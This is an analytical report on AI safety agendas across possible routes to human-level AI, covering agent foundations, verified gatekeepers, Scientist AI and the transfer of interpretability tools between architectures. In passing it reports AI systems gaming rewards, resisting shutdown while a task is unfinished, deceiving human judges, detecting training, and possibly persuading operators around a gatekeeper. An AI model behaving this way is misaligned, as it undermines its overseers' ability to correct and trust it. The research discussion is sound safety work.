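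Even a completely readable goal can have results nobody expected. Byrnes retells how a student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. The program learned to place moves extremely far away, which made its opponent run out of memory and crash, so the program won by default. Each move was legal under rules anyone could read, but the rules didn't mention the opponent's memory. A hybrid that plans in the real world would have many more such gaps to exploit.

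The benefit also shrinks as the symbolic part grows. If a general machine learned a hundred million rules, people could still trace any single conclusion, but nobody could read the whole system to predict what it would do next. Hybrids therefore offer the most safety in narrow tasks that need few rules, and a system limited to such tasks would fall short of HLMI.

### What each route removes and adds

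With current deep learning, nobody writes down the goals that a network ends up with, people can't easily read its calculations, and training rewards whatever a judge happens to approve. The other routes change these problems in different ways:

| Route | What it removes or eases | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI | Humans provide a working example of how a reward function can lead to kindness | Less human behaviour to imitate, and values that keep changing as the machine learns |
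| Whole brain emulation | Nobody has to specify human values | Errors in copying, great speed and power for one mind, and a risk of neuromorphic AI on the way |
| Objective-driven AI | The objective is separate and readable, and engineers can inspect plans before the system acts | A planner that searches for flaws in its guardrails and leaves no reasoning in words |
| Statistical-symbolic hybrids | People can check individual steps of reasoning | Clear symbols whose meaning depends on an opaque network |

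Of the four routes, only emulation avoids having to specify the machine's goals, but it depends on the most technology that doesn't exist. In the other three, someone still has to choose the objective or reward. Objective-driven systems and hybrids make that choice easier to see, which helps people catch careless mistakes but helps much less when a wrong rule looks right to everyone who reads it.

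Testing before release gets harder on both routes that copy the brain. A brain-like AGI must keep learning in order to be useful, and an emulated person would learn as people do, so both would change after passing the test. An objective-driven planner could in principle run with a frozen world model and fixed cost functions. Developers could then rely on old test results for longer, but the planner couldn't learn anything lasting from its work.

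## Safety agendas meant to hold for any route

Christiano bet on one route to HLMI when he chose to work on prosaic AI. To avoid such a bet, other researchers look for results that would apply to HLMI however people build it.

A funder who doesn't know which route will produce HLMI should want results that hold for any route, but an agenda that seeks them isn't always the better choice. The safety agenda in the earlier examples had a 50% chance of working if HLMI came from deep learning and a 10% chance otherwise. An agenda with a 20% chance on every route is better only if deep learning has less than a 25% chance of producing HLMI first. The claim that an agenda holds for any route also needs checking, because a research programme can assume nothing about the finished machine and still depend on a particular kind of AI to do the research.

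### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on what it called highly reliable agent designs, later known as agent foundations. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve goals. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out the programme in 2014. They wanted to describe how an ideal agent would reason with unlimited computing power, because they doubted that anyone could build a trustworthy agent without first being able to describe one. Soares compared this to Claude Shannon's 1950 explanation of how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess, which came 47 years before a computer beat the world champion.

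The best-known ideal agent was Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with about a thousand times the weight. AIXI drops the programs that contradict its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the rest. But AIXI is modeled as separate from its world, like someone playing a video game, so it can't represent the possibility that a falling anvil will destroy the computer it runs on. A real machine is much smaller than the world it belongs to. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI called the resulting problems "embedded agency".

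One of these problems is how a machine can verify a successor before building it. Suppose the machine reasons by formal proof, and will build a successor only after proving that every action the successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor uses the same axioms, the machine has to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent formal system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The machine could verify a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

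MIRI's most admired result, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), concerns uncertainty about mathematics, such as when a machine has to act on a guess about a calculation it hasn't finished. The paper treats the machine's probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited losses could make unlimited profits from them. It gives an algorithm that meets this condition but is far too slow to use.

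None of this mathematics depends on neurons or gradients, so MIRI's researchers could expect it to outlast any particular method of building AI. But it may not describe any machine people actually build.

### Realism about rationality

In 2018 the safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory. He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define exactly, with biological fitness, which is a useful idea but depends on too many details of an organism's environment for a short equation to capture. Ngo suspected that rationality was more like fitness. If so, theorems about ideal agents might apply to real ones too loosely to be much use.

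Rohin Shah, co-author of the 2019 map, later argued that an imprecise theory can guide work that rests directly on it but can't support several further layers of theory. MIRI seemed to need those layers, because ideal reasoning is a long way from a working machine. Demski and Garrabrant defended their work more modestly, as a way to become less confused about agents, and didn't claim that engineers would copy the equations into a design. MTAIR's members tried to model this disagreement and found that the participants didn't agree on what it was about.

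Some evidence supports the modest defence. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues analysed an agent with a shutdown button. An agent that values finishing its task more than being off will resist the button, while one that values being off more has a reason to get it pressed. If it values the two exactly equally, it has no reason to keep the button working. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which some frontier language models resisted shutdown while a task was incomplete. The models may have picked this up from human text or from training that rewards finished tasks. In both cases, Soares and colleagues had still identified something worth testing, and they needed only to compare the agent's values, without an exact theory of rationality.

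MIRI's leaders said in 2020 that a newer, mostly private line of research hadn't worked out. In January 2024 they put communication and policy ahead of technical research because they no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team later that year. In a 2025 book, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. The halt would rely on controlling computing hardware.

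Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An observer can recover this model from the agent's choices without reading any parameters, so the method would work as well on an emulated animal as on a neural network. But the proof covers only simple environments that the agent can observe completely, and the observer has to give the agent a great many carefully constructed goals.

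The word "designs" in the description of MIRI's programme implies that developers can decide how an agent reasons. A theory of how a trustworthy agent should reason is most useful to people who can make that decision. The developers of a neural network choose a training procedure and get whatever reasoning it produces, and an emulated brain comes with its reasoning already in place. The theory might help people recognise a dangerous agent on either route, but they could build to its specifications only if they wrote much of the machine themselves, as in some hybrids. HLMI as MTAIR defines it could also be a collection of specialised programs, and a theory of one agent with one set of goals may not apply to that at all.

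Because agent foundations progresses slowly, its usefulness also depends on the route. In the earlier made-up forecast, deep learning came first in 77% of the cases where HLMI arrived within five years and 6% of those where it took more than fifteen. If agent foundations needs another fifteen years, it will mostly be ready for machines that aren't current deep learning. It is the most general of these agendas in theory, but funding it means giving up the most practical use. It makes more sense as a small investment for cases where HLMI arrives late than as insurance for every case.

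### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David "davidad" Dalrymple, Bengio and other researchers proposed a different way to avoid depending on the route. They would seek a guarantee that the AI's effects are acceptable, whatever happens inside it. A world model would describe mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification would define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would check a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

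The specification might limit how much risk the AI adds compared with doing nothing:

P(harm | the AI acts) − P(harm | it does nothing) ≤ ε

Suppose an AI controls the pressure in a gas pipeline. Engineers look for a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 in every dangerous state. They then check that, according to the world model, the AI's next action never raises the expected value of B, whatever state the pipeline is in. If B starts at b, it follows that

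P(the pipeline ever reaches a dangerous state) ≤ b

If b is 0.001, the chance of danger is at most 0.1%, however long the AI runs. The function B serves as a certificate. In *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Nora Ammann explains that such certificates are appealing because checking one is far easier than finding it. A neural network can search for the certificate, and people need to trust only the small program that checks it.

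The check covers what the AI does in each state and requires few assumptions about how it decides. If the AI is too complicated to analyse in advance, a gatekeeper can examine each proposed action and hand control to a simple backup when it can't verify the action. The AI behind the gatekeeper could be a language model, a brain-like AGI or an emulated person. It must be confined, though, because a gatekeeper doesn't help if the AI can act through another channel, such as by persuading its operators.

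### The trouble with world models

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proving something about a model of the world does not prove it about the world itself. Researchers know the exact rules of chess but have no comparable rules for a human body or a society, and they could never measure the starting state of either in enough detail. A proof might limit the chance of disaster to one in a million within the model. But if there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, and a 10% chance of disaster when it does, the real chance is about one in a thousand, and a better proof won't reduce it.

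Supporters can make the model more cautious. Ammann wants a modelling language that can represent Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller doesn't know the right probability and may give a range instead. The guarantee then has to hold for the worst case in the range. But if the range is wide enough, the verifier will reject nearly every useful action. Ammann also proposes monitoring whether new observations still fit the model. This would help if the pipeline slowly corroded, but the warning might come too late if it burst.

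These replies work best for machines that people already model well, and the objection still stands for most of what makes HLMI valuable. HLMI would also do the work of managers and scientists, where much of the risk comes from how people respond to what it tells them. A gatekeeper for an HLMI that advises a government would need a model of the government, rather than the model of gas and valves that a pipeline requires.

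### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show frontier AI doing economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on methods for safety-critical uses.

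The programme later dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. The programme moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who succeeded him, wrote in May 2026 that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

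According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in December 2026, the agency has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but existing projects will run to their scheduled end. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

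ARIA attributed these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to the difficulty of building world models. But that objection is weakest in the area the programme has moved to, because programming languages have exact rules. A model of a program can therefore be nearly perfect, apart from hardware faults and the assumptions about attackers. Verified software also withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in an earlier American military programme, including on a helicopter that carried people. The remaining obstacle was the human work needed to produce proofs, which AI may now be able to do.

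The programme needs AI agents to write the models and proofs, and the intended agents are today's language models. A proof checker will reject a dishonest agent's false proof, but it can't detect a misleading specification. Ammann lists as an open question whether alignment methods will survive "paradigm changes" and whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". The work therefore assumes that deep learning will stay useful and reasonably honest while people build the tools, but not that HLMI will come from deep learning.

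That assumption is much weaker than the ones behind the agendas for language models, and the finished products don't depend on it. A verified firewall blocks the attacks its proof covers whether the attacker is a neural network or an emulated hacker. A funder can therefore support work that is useful in practice and doesn't depend on the route to HLMI. The tradeoff is a narrower scope, since secure software would limit the damage a misaligned HLMI could do but wouldn't make the HLMI safe.

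### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads research at the non-profit LawZero. He thinks AI becomes dangerous when it acquires goals that nobody gave it, either by imitating people or by learning to please them. His alternative, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about what happens next.

The first step is to rewrite the training data. A claim on a web page that a drug cures migraine becomes the statement that a certain author made this claim on a certain date. The statement that the drug cures migraine is separate and hidden, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability as part of explaining why people wrote what they did. Bengio and colleagues hope that the Predictor will learn to explain human goals without adopting them.

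Training then moves the Predictor towards the probability that Bayes' rule would give:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context and D is the fixed set of training data. The essential rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. It may predict that a forecast would cause a bank run, but training must not reward it for causing or preventing one.

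Such forecasts raise a problem of embedded agency. Suppose announcing a 90% chance of a bank run would frighten depositors enough to make 90% correct, while announcing 10% would calm them enough to make 10% correct. Either forecast would be accurate once announced, so choosing between them means choosing how likely the run is. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to separate code with written criteria that people can audit.

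That code also includes a guardrail. It asks the Predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it:

log-odds(harm | release) − log-odds(harm | withhold) ≥ α

The system withholds an answer if giving it would raise the risk of harm by more than a threshold α, measured on a logarithmic scale. A threshold of 0.5 would block an answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2%, which is an increase of about 0.7 on that scale. People still have to define the harm, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably be enough to solve the alignment problem. They think a rougher definition is enough here because nothing trains the Predictor to get around it.

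### The safety case

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could cause great harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way, over many questions. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

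The proof takes only a few lines, and the hard part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss the danger 100 times per user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that this is only an illustration. Errors in a neural network are often related, and a single false belief, such as that a certain style of persuasion is harmless, could cause all 10,000. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, R would be at least 1%.

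They answer that a systematic mistake of this kind would clash with many related statements, and training penalises such inconsistency. That is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R directly. Experiments could show that R is too large, but they couldn't prove that it is small enough. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that developers build around the Predictor.

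Scientist AI depends on the route more than the other agendas do, because its Predictor is a neural network trained by gradient descent, mostly on human text. Bengio and colleagues expect it to use the same architectures, data and computing power as ordinary language models. Under MTAIR's definition, it would be current deep learning with a different training objective. Only its role as a guardrail is more general, since it could in principle evaluate any machine's plans if they are expressed in words. But it would have to predict the behaviour of a brain-like AGI or an emulation without examples of either in its training data.

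It also rules out a method behind much of deep learning's recent progress, reinforcement learning that rewards the Predictor for what its outputs bring about. The Predictor can still learn from completed proofs and program runs, which count as facts. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could in principle match a language model's text prediction, but they haven't tested this. They would put any planning into the surrounding code, whose safety needs a separate argument. Read strictly, the rule would also stop a company from choosing its next Predictor based on how customers reacted to the last one.

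By late 2026 LawZero had published the theory but no results from a working Predictor. The safety case describes what the system for rewriting data must do but does not supply one. The one experimental paper on LawZero's research page in November tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers blanked out or added noise to a model's activations during one sentence, and the models could identify which sentence, often perfectly. Developers use similar blanking in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This is a useful warning for any agenda that relies on models behaving the same in training and in use, but it is not evidence that a Scientist AI would work.

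LawZero's first goal is more modest. It wants to build a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The guardrail could be useful well before HLMI, and companies could compare it with the monitors they already use. A funder should treat it as a bet on deep learning, and ask LawZero for that comparison before paying extra for the promise that its work will hold for any route to HLMI.

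## Whether safety work survives a change of method

Nobody can yet test whether a safety agenda will work on HLMI built by a different method. But the leading method of building AI has changed twice in about a decade, and each time safety researchers had to adapt their work or drop it. Some have also deliberately moved tools from one kind of neural network to another. Both kinds of case are evidence about carry-over, the share of a safety result's value that survives a change of method.

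The earlier examples gave an agenda a 50% chance of working under deep learning and 10% otherwise, which implies a carry-over of 20%. With carry-over, the sum over routes becomes

value of an agenda = v × (p + (1 − p) × c)

Here v is the agenda's value if current deep learning produces HLMI, p is the probability that it does, and c is the carry-over. With v at 50%, p at 60% and c at 20%, the total is 34%, as before. The 20% is an invented figure, though, and a carry-over of 60% would raise the total to 42%.

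### From games to language models

From about 2015 to 2019, the most celebrated AI systems learned to play games by reinforcement learning, and safety researchers mostly studied agents trained this way. Language models then became the leading systems, and since 2024 developers have increasingly trained them with reinforcement learning too.

Preference learning survived both changes best. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach agents tasks for which nobody could write a reward. A person compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. These comparisons trained a reward model, and the agent trained on its scores, as language models do now. About 900 comparisons taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The method also worked on Atari games, though often less well than training on the game's own score.

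OpenAI applied the method to a language model in 2019 and used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The formula linking scores to choices stayed the same, but text needed an extra term:

reward = r(answer) − β × log(P_new(answer) ÷ P_old(answer))

The second part penalises the model for departing from what it would have written before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, training tends to produce strange text that the reward model scores highly. The simulated robot was trained from scratch, so it had no earlier behaviour worth preserving.

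OpenAI reported in 2017 that a robot hand meant to grasp an object had learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the people judging it to be holding the object. This weakness also carried over to language models, whose judges have the same trouble with proofs that only look right.

The second change replaced the method in part of the training process. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had used simple rules to check answers when it trained R1 to reason, because a learned reward model was too easy to exploit in long training runs. It brought preference models back in a later stage to make R1 helpful and harmless.

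The concepts in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, have lasted better than its suggested remedies. The paper used a cleaning robot to explain five problems. One was reward hacking, in which a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The idea fits today's models well, since they extract expected answers from the files of a programming test. Among the remedies, trip wires (weaknesses that developers plant to see whether an agent exploits them) resemble the traps in some current tests, but most of the other remedies never became standard practice. For "scalable oversight", the paper proposed that agents learn from rewards they saw only occasionally, while debate and AI-assisted judges came later.

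Another of the five problems was harmful side effects. Researchers tried to prevent them by penalising an agent for changing what it could still do afterwards. Turner's version measured how well the agent could still achieve a collection of other goals. This is easy to calculate in a small game, but nobody knows how to do it for a language model with access to a company's email. Researchers mostly stopped using the method as language models became dominant, but the problem returned when agents began to act on real computers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

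*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced a set of small games for testing such agents. In each game, the agent could see its reward but not a second score, which measured what the designers wanted. In one, a supervisor punished the agent for taking a shortcut but was present only some of the time. The games are of little use for testing language models, but evaluators still separate what a model can see from what they score, and check whether it behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

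Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to their goals. It often assumes that people choose better actions more often:

P(action) ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

β now stands for how reliably the person chooses well. Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley built a safety agenda around this in 2016, in which a machine is unsure what people want, learns by watching them, and so has a reason to let them switch it off. One difficulty is that a strange goal pursued well can look the same as an ordinary goal pursued badly. Language models then learned a great deal about what people want from text, and comparisons were easier to collect than demonstrations of ideal behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is still a working method in robotics, but in language model safety it survives mostly as the idea that a machine should be uncertain about its objective.

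Circuit analysis began with image classifiers. Around 2020, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI traced how parts of one network fitted together, such as how units that responded to wheels and windows fed a unit that responded to cars. The concern in MTAIR about transfer to language networks proved largely right for the findings, since a map of one classifier's units doesn't help anyone understand a language model. But the approach did transfer, and researchers still look for meaningful parts, trace the connections between them and make changes to test their explanations.

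They had to change the parts they looked for, because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Many now use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations x as a combination of a few "features":

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and only a few of the f values are nonzero for any given input. Researchers hope that people can name what each feature represents.

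### Carrying a tool from one transformer to another

Almost all leading language models are transformers. For each new word fragment, a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier text. Each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Many interpretability tools work on this list.

Even two transformers arrange these numbers differently, so a tool from one means nothing in the other until someone translates it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, did this for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One of their tools was a refusal direction, the average activations on 128 harmful requests minus the average on 128 harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. They ran the same unlabelled prompts through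 both models of a pair, fitted a linear map from one set of activations to the other, and sent the refusal direction through the map. They measured

recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) ÷ (effect of target's own tool − effect of no tool)

A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised recovery to 102%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2%, and random directions recovered at most 1%. A tool for picking correct answers showed a similar pattern on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI games. Adding unlabelled questions with candidate answers to the general map's data raised recovery from 16% to 88%.

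Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a linear map can lose any part of a tool that the data used to fit the map doesn't cover. This matters for safety because researchers can easily collect harmful requests but may have no examples of a new model scheming. They also can't fit a map until the new model is running. Anyone who has the prompts can rebuild a refusal direction directly in the new model, so transferring it saves little work. Its transfer is mainly evidence that the two models refuse in a similar way. The paper also cites less encouraging work by Syed, in which directions mapped between model families changed behaviour about as much as random directions did.

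### Recurrent and diffusion models

Mamba, which appeared in December 2023, does without attention. It is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network that compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. In simplified form, it updates the state with each new fragment x:

new state = A × old state + B × x

A and B depend on the input. Mamba keeps a residual stream, which gives tools built for transformers somewhere to attach.

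Within months, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three interpretability tools developed for transformers on the recurrent networks Mamba and RWKV, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* In one test, they trained Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on easy questions without Bob could still pick out the right answers to hard questions with him, scoring above 70% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change behaviour, was weaker. It shifted the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points in Mamba and 20 in a similar transformer, and had little or no effect on flattery or refusal, two behaviours that safety researchers particularly want to control. In larger models, steering affected those two behaviours less in RWKV than in a transformer.

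Mamba networks and transformers appear to learn similar features. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Mamba and from Pythia, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It then matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature most often active on the same words. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starts. Single neurons had almost no matches. However, the closest feature matches were mostly simple features that responded to one word or punctuation mark. Complex features typically had correlations of 0.3 to 0.8, and a feature for deception would presumably be complex.

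Small differences between architectures can still make a tool fail. Wang and colleagues found that Mamba often writes information about a word into its state only when it reaches the next word, so a researcher who checks the state at the original word may find nothing. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj and Joshi, 2026) reports that a small Mamba model represents unrelated formatting oddities in the same "junk drawer" neurons, while a small Pythia model keeps them separate. Interventions can also do more damage in Mamba than in a transformer. For *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed activations related to factual knowledge and measured perplexity on nine kinds of fact. Perplexity rose on all nine in Mamba, by a factor of between 1.5 and nearly 6,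 but fell on seven of the nine in a transformer.

Mamba has no attention heads to inspect, so Sunku Mohan and colleagues had to reconstruct something similar from its equations. This helped them find a bottleneck, and amplifying the activations there raised performance scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models. They note that interpretability had previously led to few practical improvements in state-space models.

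Studying the state itself requires new tools. Several recurrent models write a grid of numbers into memory for each fragment of text, but a standard autoencoder's features are plain lists of numbers, which can't replace such a write. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) builds each feature by multiplying a column of numbers by a row, which matches the grid's shape and takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Young replaced one of the model's own writes with a feature and compared the result with deleting the write. Replacement kept the final prediction closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4% of positions in a small Qwen model and 88.1% in Mamba-2. Deletion is a weak baseline, though, and on a Qwen model five times larger the same method did no better than chance.

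A technique that works almost perfectly on one version of an architecture can be useless on the next. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), a study of reading concepts from a model's recurrent state before the model names them, also reports attempts to make models name a chosen concept by editing the state and the residual stream together. On Mamba-2, this raised the number of successes from 114 to 333 out of 335 trials. On Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both never did. The two models were not tested on matched tasks, so differences in the questions may explain some of the drop.

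Diffusion language models are further from ordinary practice. They start with blanked-out text and fill it in over many steps, in almost any order. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of them, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to choose whether to train on blank or filled positions, and they steered at every step instead of once. With these changes, steering often worked better than in comparable ordinary models. At the deepest layer tested, Dream scored 0.38 on a measure combining the strength of the intended concept with fluency, while the comparable ordinary model scored −0.02.

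An autoencoder trained on Dream before instruction tuning, an ordinary round of further training, still worked afterwards at every layer except the deepest. Steering had worked best at that layer.

Looped models matter more immediately, because GPT-6 Astra already uses some looping and interpretability tools have not kept up. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) applied five interpretability methods to eight looped models and described the analysis of such models as still in its infancy.

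A successful transfer can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which sparse autoencoders failed to generalise to new settings, and cites a proof that some methods can produce explanations even for random networks. If a method can "explain" a network that has learned nothing, its success on Mamba is weak evidence that it has found anything real. The random controls that Young and Armstrong and colleagues used are therefore as important as their main results.

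### Why the record flatters carry-over

All these systems are neural networks, and the language models among them learned from human text. The similar features in Mamba and Pythia may come more from their shared training data than from a general law about how minds represent things. The architecture experiments also used small models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and none detected a capable model hiding a plan.

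Ideas that survived are also easier to notice. Someone who traces today's safety methods back to their origins will find preference learning but miss everything that disappeared. It is fairer to start with lists that researchers wrote before the change, such as the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and the eight environments in "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017). Most of the concepts in these papers are still in use, but most of the methods are not. Even this check is biased towards survival, since both papers are famous partly because the researchers who wrote them went on to lead safety work on language models and brought their ideas with them. Less might survive a change of method that also replaced the people in charge.

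Adapting the work also took time. Preference learning took five years to go from training a simulated robot to do backflips to training InstructGPT. Researchers tried existing tools on Mamba within about four months, but Young's redesigned autoencoder came almost two and a half years after Mamba's release. If HLMI arrives a few months after a new method takes over, only tools that work on that method almost immediately will be useful.

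### An estimate

The figures below are judgements. No experiment has measured the share of a safety result's value that survives.

One way to estimate how much safety work survives a change of method is to score the five cases from the record. Preference learning might get 80%, *Concrete Problems* 40%, vision circuits 30%, and inverse reinforcement learning and the gridworlds 20% each, for an average of 38%. These cases involved a large change in what AI systems learned to do. Less work seems to be lost when only the architecture changes, because many tools for transformers worked on recurrent and diffusion models after some redesign.

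The other way is to divide a typical result into its parts. Suppose 30% of its value lies in the concept, 50% in a method researchers can run again, and 20% in something fitted to one system, such as a particular probe. If a change within deep learning preserves 90% of the concept's value, 50% of the method's and 10% of the fitted part's, carry-over is 27 + 25 + 2, or 54%. If a move outside deep learning preserves 50% of the concept's value, 10% of the method's and none of the fitted part's, carry-over is 15 + 5, or 20%.

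| Change | Judged carry-over | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture, similar training on human text | 40–75% | Features are similar, but tools need redesign and some fail |
| New main way of training, still neural networks | 25–60% | Concepts last better than methods |
| Statistical-symbolic hybrid | 15–45% | Tools still apply to the neural part |
| Brain-like AGI | 10–35% | Reward hacking still applies, but the learning algorithm is unknown |
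| Whole brain emulation | 0–15% | No reward to design and no training run to supervise |

A reasonable range is 30% to 70% for all changes within deep learning together, with a central guess of 50%, and 5% to 35% for other routes, with a central guess of 20%. The second range rests on argument alone. It is above zero partly because methods have crossed between brains and machines before. Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain cells in the visual cortex. Both ranges assume that researchers have a year or two to adapt their tools, and both should be lower if they don't.

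The central guess for deep learning also changes an earlier example, in which an agenda's chance of working fell from 50% to 10% if some feature of today's systems disappeared. If the agenda kept half its value, that chance would fall only to 25%, and its overall chance of working would be 26.5% instead of 22%. But few projects are likely to keep close to the average share of their value. Preference learning kept most of its value and the gridworlds kept little, which would have been hard to predict in 2017.

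## How the route affects who holds advanced AI

Even if a safety method still works when HLMI is built by a different route, the people who build HLMI have to learn about it. A researcher could know someone in each group if only three groups build HLMI, but if thousands do, most of them will never hear of the method.

The route to HLMI affects how many groups hold it through four factors: the cost of building the first system, the cost of running copies, how easily the method leaks or others rediscover it, and how fast the leader pulls ahead. High costs keep competitors out. Leaks make it easier for them to enter, but a leader who pulls ahead fast enough may win before competitors can use what leaked.

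### MTAIR's module on distribution

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* asks whether HLMI would be "distributed by default", meaning without a Manhattan Project-style effort that gathers most of the world's AI research in one place. The MTAIR model treats such an effort as a separate way for HLMI to become concentrated.

The module's most important technical input is whether AI makes a sudden jump in ability around HLMI, because one project would presumably make the jump first and be the only leader for a time. Without a jump, high fixed costs could still keep most competitors out. Large gains from extra hardware also favour the leader, which can spend its profits on more chips. HLMI is more likely to be distributed if AI systems can easily trade what they have learned or improvements to their code.

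The other factors that affect who holds advanced AI are mostly social. Projects that are behind can catch up if imitation is easier than discovery, but not if leaders keep their innovations secret, buy their rivals or eliminate them. Fast growth would make all three easier for the leader, because AI research would speed up more than the rest of society. It doesn't guarantee that control of advanced AI will be concentrated, because every project might speed up equally.

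In MTAIR's model, the kind of HLMI affects the result only through the four technical inputs. These effects are mostly presumed, and MTAIR's members write that fixed costs and tradeable knowledge are "presumably" affected. Their clearest example concerns the jump in capability. A brain emulation that is 99% complete probably has far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one, so the last step could take a project from almost nothing to HLMI.

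For other routes, the size of the jump depends on whether the last thing missing is ideas or hardware. If it is ideas, MTAIR assumes that the remaining breakthroughs are about equally large, so the last one adds more when few remain. If it is hardware, the jump depends on whether a system with slightly less computation would be almost as good. MTAIR gives a cartoonish example in which a larger language model raises its score on a test from 99% to 99.9%, exactly on trend. But the larger model can plan a year ahead instead of a day, so it can run a company while the smaller one writes news articles. The leader's abilities could therefore jump even while benchmark scores improve steadily.

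In MTAIR's summary of expert views, only Yudkowsky expects a jump around HLMI, and only he expects HLMI to be concentrated. He and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, but Christiano expects HLMI to be distributed. Hanson also expects distributed HLMI, but no explosion.

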